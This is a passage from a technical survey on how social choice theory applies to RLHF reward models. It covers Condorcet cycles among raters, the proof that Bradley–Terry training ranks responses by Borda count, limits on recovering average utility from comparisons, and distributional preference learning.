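| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

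Each man decides whether he or nobody reads the book. Prude's decision rules out "Prude reads it", and Lewd's rules out "nobody reads it". Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so unanimity rules out "Lewd reads it", the only option left.

This argument doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives or require a transitive group ranking, so weakening independence, the usual way around Arrow's theorem, doesn't help.

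Mishra adapts Sen's example to three responses about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) the matter is complicated. He gives rater A the ranking 3, 1, 2 and rater B the ranking 2, 3, 1. These rankings produce no contradiction, because response 2 is B's favourite and so unanimity can't rule it out. To reproduce Sen's contradiction, B would have to rank the responses 1, 2, 3, and A would need the final say between 1 and 3 and B between 2 and 3.

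It is also unclear why either rater should have the final say over what a model tells everybody. If a response goes to only one user, a developer can let that user decide. Sen's conflict then arises only when people care about what others read, as Prude and Lewd do. If each decides for himself, Lewd reads the book, though both would rather Prude read it. Many people would accept that outcome so that each person can choose what he reads. The theorem therefore shows that, for some combinations of preferences, respecting two people's rights means overriding something they agree on. It doesn't show that a model must violate someone's private preferences.

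Mishra recommends models aligned with particular groups or tasks instead of one model for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several systems, and compare this to diners splitting up because they can't agree on a restaurant. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, that some bodies, such as a national government, may need a single system, and that systems with different goals could come into conflict.

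### How raters differ from an electorate

Arrow had in mind a fixed group of people who each rank every option. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the ways in which reward modelling departs from this picture:

| | Election | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Endless possible prompts and responses, of which raters see a sample |
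| Ballots | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every candidate | Each rater compares a few pairs, and the raters may not represent the population |
| Result | One or several winners | A score for any response, including ones nobody has rated |
| Measure of success | Conditions on the rule, or how much voters benefit | Accuracy or benefit on new prompts and responses |

None of these differences gets around Arrow's theorem. For any one prompt and finite set of responses, the scores still give a ranking, and a procedure that uses only part of each rater's opinion can't meet conditions that are impossible to meet with all of it. Missing comparisons also create a problem that elections with full ballots avoid. In the five-rater example, suppose a developer has each pair of responses judged once, by a rater drawn at random each time. Medium always beats short. Long beats medium with probability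 3/5, and short beats long with probability 2/5, so the three labels have a 24% chance of forming a cycle, even though the five raters' majorities don't form one.

Dai and Fleisig divide the problem into combining raters' preferences and predicting preferences about new responses, and observe that research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with prediction. Some conditions from voting theory, such as the requirement that a rule never produce a tie, lose their meaning when the aim is to score responses instead of choosing a winner. Others need restating. Unanimity, for example, now requires that if everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the scores must differ by more than that margin too, even for responses that no rater has seen.

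Their version of the Condorcet condition changes the setting and also replaces the majority with an average. It requires the reward model to favour one response over another when the population's average preference does so by more than a set margin. They say that this captures the idea of majority preference, but two raters with strong feelings can outweigh three with mild ones in an average. Because averages can't form a cycle, the restated condition avoids Condorcet's paradox, but only by adding one person's utility to another's, which Arrow refused to do.

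Conitzer and colleagues accept the impossibility results and argue that developers should use social choice theory anyway. They conclude from Arrow's theorem that independence of irrelevant alternatives should be weakened, which leaves many rules to choose from. They expect a principled method to be fairer, more widely accepted and, on factual questions, more accurate, since a varied group is less likely to overlook something important. They reply to the worry that conflicting feedback will produce an inconsistent model by arguing that voting theory is the field that has studied such inconsistencies and how to prevent them.

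One of their proposals would make the voting rule explicit, as Mishra wanted. Several raters would rank the same responses, a chosen voting rule would combine their rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result. Another would train a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response, then combine its predictions for a representative sample of the population. They accept that some features of democratic voting may not carry over. For example, developers might reasonably give experienced raters more weight, and the "voters" could be ethical principles instead of people.

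### Why no score fits a cycle

In a Condorcet cycle, a reward model has to disagree with at least one majority. If response 1 scores above response 2, and 2 above 3, then 1 also scores above 3, whatever the raters think. The Bradley–Terry model makes a stronger demand, because it ties the size of each score gap to a vote share. Write $p_{12}$ for the share of raters who prefer response 1 to response 2. The log-odds of that choice, $\ln\frac{p_{12}}{1-p_{12}}$, must equal $r_1 - r_2$. If the model fits all three vote shares, then

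$$\ln\frac{p_{12}}{1-p_{12}}+\ln\frac{p_{23}}{1-p_{23}}+\ln\frac{p_{31}}{1-p_{31}}=(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+(r_3-r_1)=0.$$

In a cycle, all three shares are above one half, so all three log-odds are positive and can't add up to zero. In Mishra's example, the log-odds are 0.20, 1.10 and 0.85, which add up to 2.15.

Training still returns scores. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit ranks response 2 first, 3 second and 1 last. It predicts that 38% of raters prefer 1 to 2, 58% prefer 2 to 3 and 53% prefer 3 to 1. The actual figures are 55%, 75% and 70%. The contradiction produces an equal error in each pair, so every prediction is about 17 points too low, which reverses the smallest majority, the one for 1 over 2.

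*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the general rule that scores can fit every vote share exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared responses. The rule assumes that the comparisons link all the responses and that no vote is unanimous. An exact fit can be impossible even without a Condorcet cycle. In an example based on Xing's, about 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, but the fitted scores put B above A because B's large win over C raises B's score.

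Xing derives this pattern without assuming that raters want different things. They may all value A most but find its advantage hard to notice, for instance because it depends on a subtle factual point, while anyone can see that B is better than C. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a close vote between equally good responses from one in which most raters missed the difference. Collecting more votes the same way would not help, because both explanations can produce the same vote shares.

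### How likely cycles are in theory

Matching every vote share may be too strict a requirement. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the reward model score the majority's choice higher in every pair. If no vote is tied, a reward model can do this if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any scores that follow this ranking meet the requirement.

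They then calculate how likely cycles are. With $n$ responses and a fixed number of raters, at least three, the probability of a cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The probability therefore approaches one as the number of *responses* grows. The theorem doesn't say that adding raters makes cycles more likely.

The result depends heavily on how the raters form their preferences. Each response has a positive weight, and the weights stay between fixed bounds however many responses there are. Each rater independently draws a random ranking, choosing the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then choosing second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The raters have no lasting differences in taste, and there are no factions.

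Under this assumption, the chance that a rater prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$s are the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with reward $\ln\lambda_i$. A reward model could therefore fit the whole population perfectly, and the cycles appear only because a small panel's majorities vary by chance. If the weights all differ and the list of responses is fixed, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the number of raters grows.

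The exception is when the weights are equal, which makes every ranking equally likely. Voting theorists call this impartial culture, and under it, adding raters doesn't remove the cycles. With three responses, the probability of a cycle is 5.6% for three raters and approaches 8.8% as their number grows. Liu and colleagues also simulated drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

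Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. If an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences over length, Black's theorem rules out a cycle, however many responses there are. Finding out which assumption is closer to the truth requires studying actual raters.

Some cycles would also do little harm. Liu and colleagues describe four responses, three of which form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them and so is the Condorcet winner. A reward model that ranks the fourth response first will lead the language model to it, however it orders the rest. Under their assumption, though, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses $n$ grows. With three raters, the probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They acknowledge that in practice raters usually rank only a few responses, and that these limits are not very informative in such cases.

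### Richer representations and hidden cycles

A reward model must give two responses the same score if its internal representation doesn't distinguish them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this affects cycles. They write the reward as $r(x,y)=g(\phi(x,y))$, where the representation $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers and $g$ turns that list into a score.

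Let $\bar p$ be the true share of raters who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be that share averaged over all pairs that look the same under $\phi$. Dong and colleagues compare the reward model's loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ with the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ that any predictor could reach if it knew every vote share. The difference splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

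Here $\Delta r$ is the score gap. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from vote shares that no set of scores can match. It has a proven lower bound that grows with the square of the log-odds total around each loop of three responses.

In the simplest example, three responses form a cycle in which each majority is two to one. One representation doesn't distinguish the first response from the third, so it must give them equal scores and predict an even split where the raters divided two to one. The cycle doesn't appear in this representation. A finer representation separates all three responses and reveals the cycle, and the log-odds around it total $3\ln 2$, about 2.08, instead of zero.

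They argue that a richer representation can therefore make a reward model worse overall, and that an intermediate level of detail is best. This doesn't follow from the decomposition. A model with a finer representation can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so its lowest achievable total loss can't be higher. In the example, refining the representation only moves loss from one part to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

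The experiments used people's ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). The representations came from pretrained text encoders, and the researchers varied how many dimensions the reward model could use. On all three datasets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, which supports their account of the two parts. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Cycles alone can't produce such a minimum when each finer representation subdivides the coarser one, so it probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores or grouped the responses. In their DPO test, for instance, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group.

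### Looking for cycles in real data

Cycles seem to be rare in political elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) covers 253 election polls in 59 countries and reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. If political opinions lie roughly on a line from left to right, Black's theorem would explain the lack of cycles. But responses to a prompt can differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution at once, so the same may not hold for raters.

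Most of the evidence about language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous responses from two models and vote for the better one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) identifies a cycle among three lower-ranked models in a set of 33,000 Arena conversations involving 20 models. Xing also found that, in Arena votes, the log-odds around loops of models differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Both analyses pool votes from different people on different prompts, so a cycle among models doesn't necessarily mean that any group of people has cyclic preferences about responses.

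A much larger analysis suggests that single scores fit these votes imperfectly for reasons largely unrelated to cycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that votes between closely related models were more lopsided than Bradley–Terry scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted.

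Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details where they differ, which makes the better one easier to pick. Multiplying the log-odds for related models by a positive number breaks the Bradley–Terry pattern, but it never changes which model the majority prefers, so it can't create a Condorcet cycle. They also tried statistical models that allow cycles, and these predicted new votes hardly any better. They caution that a reward model scores individual responses to a prompt, so the Arena results may not carry over.

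Other work on cycles examines sources other than disagreement among people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often AI judges contradicted themselves when they compared three answers to the same question: 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. To test a reward model that can represent cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) had to build them from sets of responses in which, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The resulting test sets, of 216 to 363 items, show that criteria can conflict in a cycle, but not that groups of raters do.

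Some developers remove cycles before training. The data pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model aligned with human judgments. This makes sense if the cycles are mistakes, and many may be. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the typical rater in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. The typical rater in another dataset, PluriHarms, did so for about a third. But if a cycle comes from three groups with settled and conflicting tastes, the same correction overrules a majority without anyone having decided to.

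To tell these cases apart, researchers would need several raters to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, and repeat the comparisons later. None of these studies did that, so how often raters form true Condorcet cycles is still unknown.

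## Reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, 1929 to 2023

When no set of scores reproduces every vote share, Bradley–Terry training has to accept some errors to reduce others, and how it balances them amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, it ranks responses by their Borda scores. The mathematics behind this result originated in work on chess.

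### From chess players to raters

In 1929 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players from their tournament results. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes the method, which gives each player a positive playing strength and finds the strengths that make the actual results most probable. Zermelo's formula for the chance of winning is now called the Bradley–Terry model, after Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it 23 years later. The reward in a reward model corresponds to the logarithm of a player's strength.

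Zermelo also proved that exactly one set of strengths, apart from a common factor, makes the results most probable if a chain of wins leads from every player to every other. If one player won every game, no chain leads to that player, and no finite strengths are best, because raising the unbeaten player's strength always makes the results more probable.

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) applied Zermelo's method to elections by counting each voter's preference between two options as one game. In their example, 18 people rank four options. More than half put option a first, and a beats b by ten votes to eight. Yet Zermelo's method rates b highest, with 39% of the total strength against 30% for a. The three researchers considered this a problem and proposed adjusting the vote counts beforehand in a way that puts option a first.

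Zermelo's formula treats games as independent, but a voter who ranks four options expresses six preferences at once, and these depend on one another. Camps and colleagues also showed that the same equations follow from the model of whole rankings that Liu and colleagues used to calculate how likely cycles are, provided the strengths make each option's expected rank equal its actual average rank. This matters for datasets like InstructGPT's, whose comparisons came from rankings.

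Halpern and colleagues trace the link with Borda in their 2026 survey. The central equation appears in Zermelo's paper, and Bradley and Terry and Lester Ford each rediscovered it in the 1950s. They all assumed that win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption the link with Borda is unsurprising, because a stronger player wins more often against every opponent. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) states it in a form close to the modern theorem. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) explores similar results while studying when ranking algorithms converge to the best ranking as random comparisons accumulate.

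Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF. Their subject is **hidden context**, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They write a rater's utility as $u(y,z)$, where $y$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context, which varies from one comparison to the next. The reward model's training data depend on $z$ only through the vote shares

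$$p(y,y') = \Pr_z\big[u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big],$$

with ties counting as half. The variable $z$ may be the rater's identity or income. It may also be the day of the week, or the instructions that the developer gave for that part of the data. It can even be a random error in the rater's judgment. The definition therefore covers both readings of a split vote, error and real disagreement, and the theorem holds on either.

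### The proof

Take one prompt with $m$ responses, and suppose raters compare every pair equally often. The Borda score of a response is its average vote share against the others:

$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y'\neq y} p(y,y')$$

*An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* notes that, for complete rankings, this gives the same order as the usual Borda points. A response that a rater ranks third out of nine gets six points, one for each response ranked below it.

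*Theorem.* If the scores $r^*$ minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, then $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$ exactly when $B(y) > B(y')$.

*Proof.* The argument follows the short version that Halpern and colleagues give.

1. With unlimited data, the loss is
$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y\neq y'} p(y,y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

2. Each pair of responses contributes two terms, one for the raters who chose $y$ and one for those who chose $y'$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and the two vote shares add up to one, so the derivative of the pair's terms with respect to $r(y)$ simplifies to $\sigma(r(y)-r(y')) - p(y,y')$. This is the predicted vote share minus the actual one. Over all pairs,
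$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{y'\neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) - p(y,y')\Big].$$

3. At the minimum every one of these derivatives is zero. Dividing by $m-1$ gives
$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big) = B(y).$$
The predicted win rate of each response, averaged over its opponents, equals its Borda score. Individual predictions can be wrong, but for each response the errors cancel.

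4. Define $f(t) = \sum_{y'}\sigma(t-r^*(y'))$, where the sum now covers all $m$ responses. The extra term, in which $y$ meets itself, is $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, so $f(r^*(y)) = (m-1)B(y)+\tfrac12$ for every $y$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so is $f$. A response therefore has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda score. ∎

The fourth step adds the extra term so that the same function $f$ applies to every response. Without it, each response would have its own function, because each has a different list of opponents.

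If the loss has no finite minimum, for instance because every rater puts the same response first, a developer can add a small penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, which guarantees exactly one minimum. The predicted and actual win rates no longer match exactly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rewards still rank responses by Borda count, because $\lambda t + f(t)$ is also strictly increasing.

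The theorem extends to the trained language model. At the exact optimum, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so ranking responses by this factor gives the Borda order. A response with a high Borda score can still be rare if the original model hardly ever wrote it. The same proof applies to DPO's implicit reward.

### What the theorem assumes

The assumption of unlimited data is the mildest of the assumptions. Real datasets often contain only a few votes on each pair, or just one, so the fitted order follows the sample's Borda scores, which may differ from the population's.

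The proof also assumes that training can raise or lower each response's score without affecting any other. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it can violate even rules that the Borda count always satisfies, such as unanimity. Shared parameters also let a reward model combine preferences across prompts. When a dataset has only two responses to a prompt, the Borda count for that prompt is a majority vote, and any compromise between more than two options has to come from what the model learned on similar prompts.

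The ranking can also depend on how the developer chooses pairs. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from some distribution, the theorem still holds, but the Borda score becomes the average vote share against an opponent from that distribution. In the five-rater example, the medium answer's vote share is 40 percentage points higher than the long answer's against short answers and 10 points lower against medium or long ones, if a response ties with its own copies. So the medium answer ranks first only if short answers make up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and below that share the long answer does.

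Even this version can fail if the developer matches responses in some other way. A chess player who wins half her games against masters may deserve a higher rating than one who wins 80% against beginners, and Zermelo's method can give her one. Each player's predicted number of wins over the games played still equals the actual number.

The theorem concerns the vote shares used in training. If developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label, every share becomes zero or one. The sum of a response's shares is then the number of majority contests it wins, which is its score under a different voting rule, the Copeland rule.

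### The five-rater example solved

Two raters rank the necklace answers medium, short, long, and three rank them long, medium, short. The Borda totals are 7 for medium, 6 for long and 2 for short.

Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set the reward of long to zero and write $a$ for the reward of medium and $b$ for that of short. The third step of the proof then gives two independent equations:

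$$\sigma(a)+\sigma(a-b) = \tfrac{7}{5}, \qquad \sigma(-a)+\sigma(-b) = \tfrac{6}{5}$$

The solution is $a\approx 0.31$ and $b\approx -1.24$. The reward model thus puts medium first, long second and short a distant third, although three of the five raters like the long answer best. Its predictions miss all three vote shares by the same amount:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
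| medium over long | 40% | 58% |
| medium over short | 100% | 82% |
| long over short | 60% | 78% |

Fitting the unanimous vote for medium over short exactly would require an infinite gap between their scores, but the two close votes together imply that medium and short are about equally good. The fit balances these by raising medium's score above long's. All of medium's lead comes from comparisons with short. If the raters compared only medium and long, long would score higher by $\ln(3/2)$, about 0.41. Arrow's independence condition forbids this dependence on a third option.

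The gap of 0.31 looks small, but at $\beta=0.1$ it multiplies the odds of the medium answer over the long one by about 21.

### Borda scores and average utility

Suppose for the moment that we can compare utilities between people, and that the aim is the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how reward learning can miss it with the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company trains it on feedback from customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Here is the example with some illustrative utilities:

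| Response | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| gives other advice | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |

Mentioning the grant is slightly worse for most students and much better for a few, so its average benefit is higher. But raters prefer the other advice in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that advice higher by $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

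Information is lost because the students only make comparisons. If they could report their utilities on a common scale, a developer could fit the scores to these numbers by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores would then converge to the average utilities, however much hidden context there was.

With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, and almost any voting rule would give the same result. A second example shows an error specific to Borda. Sixty percent of raters value response A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value response B at 3, and the others, who all value A at 0, value B at 1. Every rater values response C at 2. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%, so in every pair the majority prefers the response with the higher average. Yet B has a Borda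 score of 0.65 and A has 0.60, so the reward model ranks B first. The vote shares are almost the same as in the example based on Xing's work, where the raters may all have valued A most.

The same paper shows that a response's Borda score is its percentile in each rater's ranking of all the responses, averaged over raters. A rater who finds the best response marvellous therefore gives it the same percentile as one who finds it slightly better than the rest. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile rises steeply around the middle and flattens at both ends, so extreme utilities count for less than they would in an average of the utilities themselves. This hurt the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

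The two orders agree under certain conditions. Let $\bar u(y)$ be the average utility of response $y$, and let $\varepsilon(y)=u(y,z)-\bar u(y)$ be the deviation due to hidden context $z$.

*Theorem.* Suppose that the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution, and that even a slight advantage in average utility affects some choices. Then the fitted scores rank the responses by average utility.

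To see why, suppose $y$ has a higher average utility than $y'$. Raters who compare the two prefer $y$ more than half the time. $y$ also beats any third response at least as often as $y'$ does, because its utility has the same spread around a higher average. So $y$ has the higher Borda score and, by the earlier theorem, the higher reward.

The conditions fit raters who share one view and make independent errors of the same typical size about every response. They fail when some responses divide people more than others. In the college example, the deviations for the answer about the grant are $-1.2$ for the majority and $+4.8$ for the minority, while those for the other advice are $+0.6$ and $-2.4$. The two responses' deviations have different distributions, and they aren't independent because each rater's two deviations have opposite signs.

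### Compromise and blandness

Borda winners tend to be responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, so that it ranks a compromise above a response backed by a narrower majority and ranks polarising responses lower. This is a strong advantage for a system that gives the same kind of answer to millions of users.

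The Borda count still takes some account of majorities. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the average Borda score is one half. A Condorcet winner takes more than half the vote against every opponent, so its score is above average and it can't come last. By the same reasoning, a response that loses every majority contest can't come first. If every rater prefers one response to another, the first also has the higher Borda score. But the Borda count gives some raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as it does some voters in elections.

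Comparison data also leave little room for other points systems. Suppose one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pairwise vote is a tie. If they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A instead, every vote is again a tie. Counting first choices gives A no votes in the first case and one in the second, so nobody could compute that count from the pairwise votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that give points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it depend on the pairwise vote shares alone. (Some rules that aren't points systems, including the Copeland rule, also need nothing more than those shares.)

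The classic complaint about the Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues trace to Balinski and Laraki, is that it favors bland options over distinctive ones. In the example above, response B was worth 3 to most people and excited no one, but it beat a response that 60% of raters valued at 10. The same could happen with jokes, poems or frank advice, where the responses some people love are often the ones others can't stand.

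How serious this is depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, which rankings don't record. Each necklace rater's utilities can be scaled from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. If the three raters who prefer the long answer value the medium one at 0.9, the medium answer averages 0.94 and the long one 0.6, so the compromise is clearly right. If those three value the medium answer at only 0.1, its average drops to 0.46, and the long answer should win. All five raters rank the answers the same way in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish them.

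Strong optimisation against any reward concentrates a language model on a few high-scoring responses. Halpern and colleagues describe this narrowing as a separate process from the Borda effect, so bland chatbots are not in themselves evidence of that effect. A model trained to tell everyone the same joke would soon seem dull, even if the voting rule had picked a daring one.

### Why comparisons can't reveal average utility

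Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average utilities from the same comparisons, even with unlimited data.

*Theorem.* For any deterministic procedure that turns comparisons into scores, there are utilities for which the scores do not rank the responses by average utility.

The proof needs only two responses and two equally common types of rater. Everybody values response A at 0. In one population, half the raters value response B at 3 and the other half at $-1$, so B averages 1 and is better than A. In another population the two values are 1 and $-3$, so B averages $-1$ and is worse. In both, exactly half the raters choose B. The procedure gets the same data and must return the same scores, so it is wrong about at least one of the populations. ∎

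These raters always choose the response they like better. If their choices are instead noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, an individual rater's error rate reveals the size of that rater's preference, because raters make more mistakes when they care less about the difference. But averaging over raters hides this information. If all raters value A above B by 0.2, A gets about 55% of the vote. A gets the same share if three quarters of them value A higher by 1 and the rest value B higher by 6, although B is then better on average by 0.75. Halpern and colleagues report that such examples exist unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage in utility, which isn't true of the model's logistic curve.

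The problem is worse for someone who cares about fairness as well as the average. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half, but an egalitarian would choose the first. A single comparison from each rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong and opposite preferences. Later work has looked for ways to solve this with a little more information from each rater. According to Halpern and colleagues, two groups of researchers showed in 2026 that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, provided each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response and some mild further conditions hold. Another group got a similar result by asking raters to pick the best of three responses. Researchers have also proposed using the time raters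 take to decide, which may indicate how strongly they feel.

All of these methods rely on assumptions about how utilities or decisions work, and most need data that ordinary preference datasets lack. For instance, a developer has to record who made each comparison to use two from the same rater. Ordinary comparisons can still be useful despite the theorem, since a rule that can't find the best response may guarantee a fairly good one.

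### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that developers at least find out where hidden context matters. Their method, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score for each response with a probability distribution, meant to show how the response's utility varies with the hidden context. The spread does not measure uncertainty due to limited data, so it does not necessarily shrink as the dataset grows.

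In the simpler of two versions, the reward model returns a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for each response, which define a normal distribution. When a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction inside is the gap between the means, measured against the combined spread. A response that wins about half of its comparisons against good and bad opponents alike gets a wide distribution, because no single score would explain such results. The other version, called categorical, divides the utility scale into ten levels and estimates a probability for each.

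The method also gives a figure for a whole dataset, the explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of variation in utility that comes from differences between responses. The rest, $1-r^2$, is due to hidden context.

The first test of the method used an artificial problem with a known answer. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 has utility $a$ for every rater. An option $a$ of 0.8 or more has utility $2a$ for half the raters and 0 for the other half, so every option's average utility is $a$. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at 0.8 because half the raters put that option at the bottom. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda score closely, and distributional preference learning correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of utilities.

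The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all the data doesn't receive the objective as an input, but it could infer the objective from the original prompts, because most of those in the harmlessness part were attempts to get the chatbot to misbehave. To make the objective hidden context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels and on both together.

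| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, mixing the objectives lowers the explained variance, as it should. The absolute values are much less informative, because 0.53 indicates mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other. A developer would need a comparable dataset to interpret them. The researchers had also created the conflict that the test detected, partly with machine-generated labels. When GPT-3.5 and the human rater applied the same objective, they agreed on only 63% of pairs, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its raters. Guessing would give 50%. It is not yet known how well the method detects differences in taste among people following the same instructions.

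The same experiment gives some idea of what happens when a single score combines two conflicting objectives. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52% of cases, and one trained on harmlessness preferred it in 4%. The model trained on both preferred it in 25%, a compromise that neither set of instructions called for. When the categorical version scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean, the rate fell from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. This suggests that the estimated spread reflected the conflict between the objectives.

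The distributions are still estimated from comparisons, so the impossibility theorem applies to them too. The population that values B at 3 or $-1$ and the one that values it at 1 or $-3$ produce identical data, so the method must return the same distributions for both. Its loss also treats the utilities of the two responses in a pair as independent, although the same rater judges both and one taste may affect both judgments. Hidden context includes carelessness, so a low $r^2$ doesn't show whether raters have different values or were tired. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with the widest spread and work out what the raters disagreed about.

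## When the reward model contradicts unanimous raters, from 2024

Work since 2024 has shown how a reward model, which computes all its scores from the same parameters, can contradict a preference that every rater shares, something the Borda count never does.

### Unanimity when scores are free

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) asked which conditions from voting theory hold when someone fits a model such as Bradley–Terry to many people's pooled comparisons. In their setup, each option has its own score. One of their examples was a system that used online workers' judgments to rank kidney patients for transplants.

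The proof of unanimity relies on swapping two scores. Suppose response A beats B more often than it loses to B, and also wins more and loses less than B against every other response. If the fit gave A the lower score, swapping the scores of A and B and leaving the rest unchanged would make the data more probable, so the original scores can't have been the best fit. The argument works for any increasing curve that links score gaps to choices, not just the logistic one.

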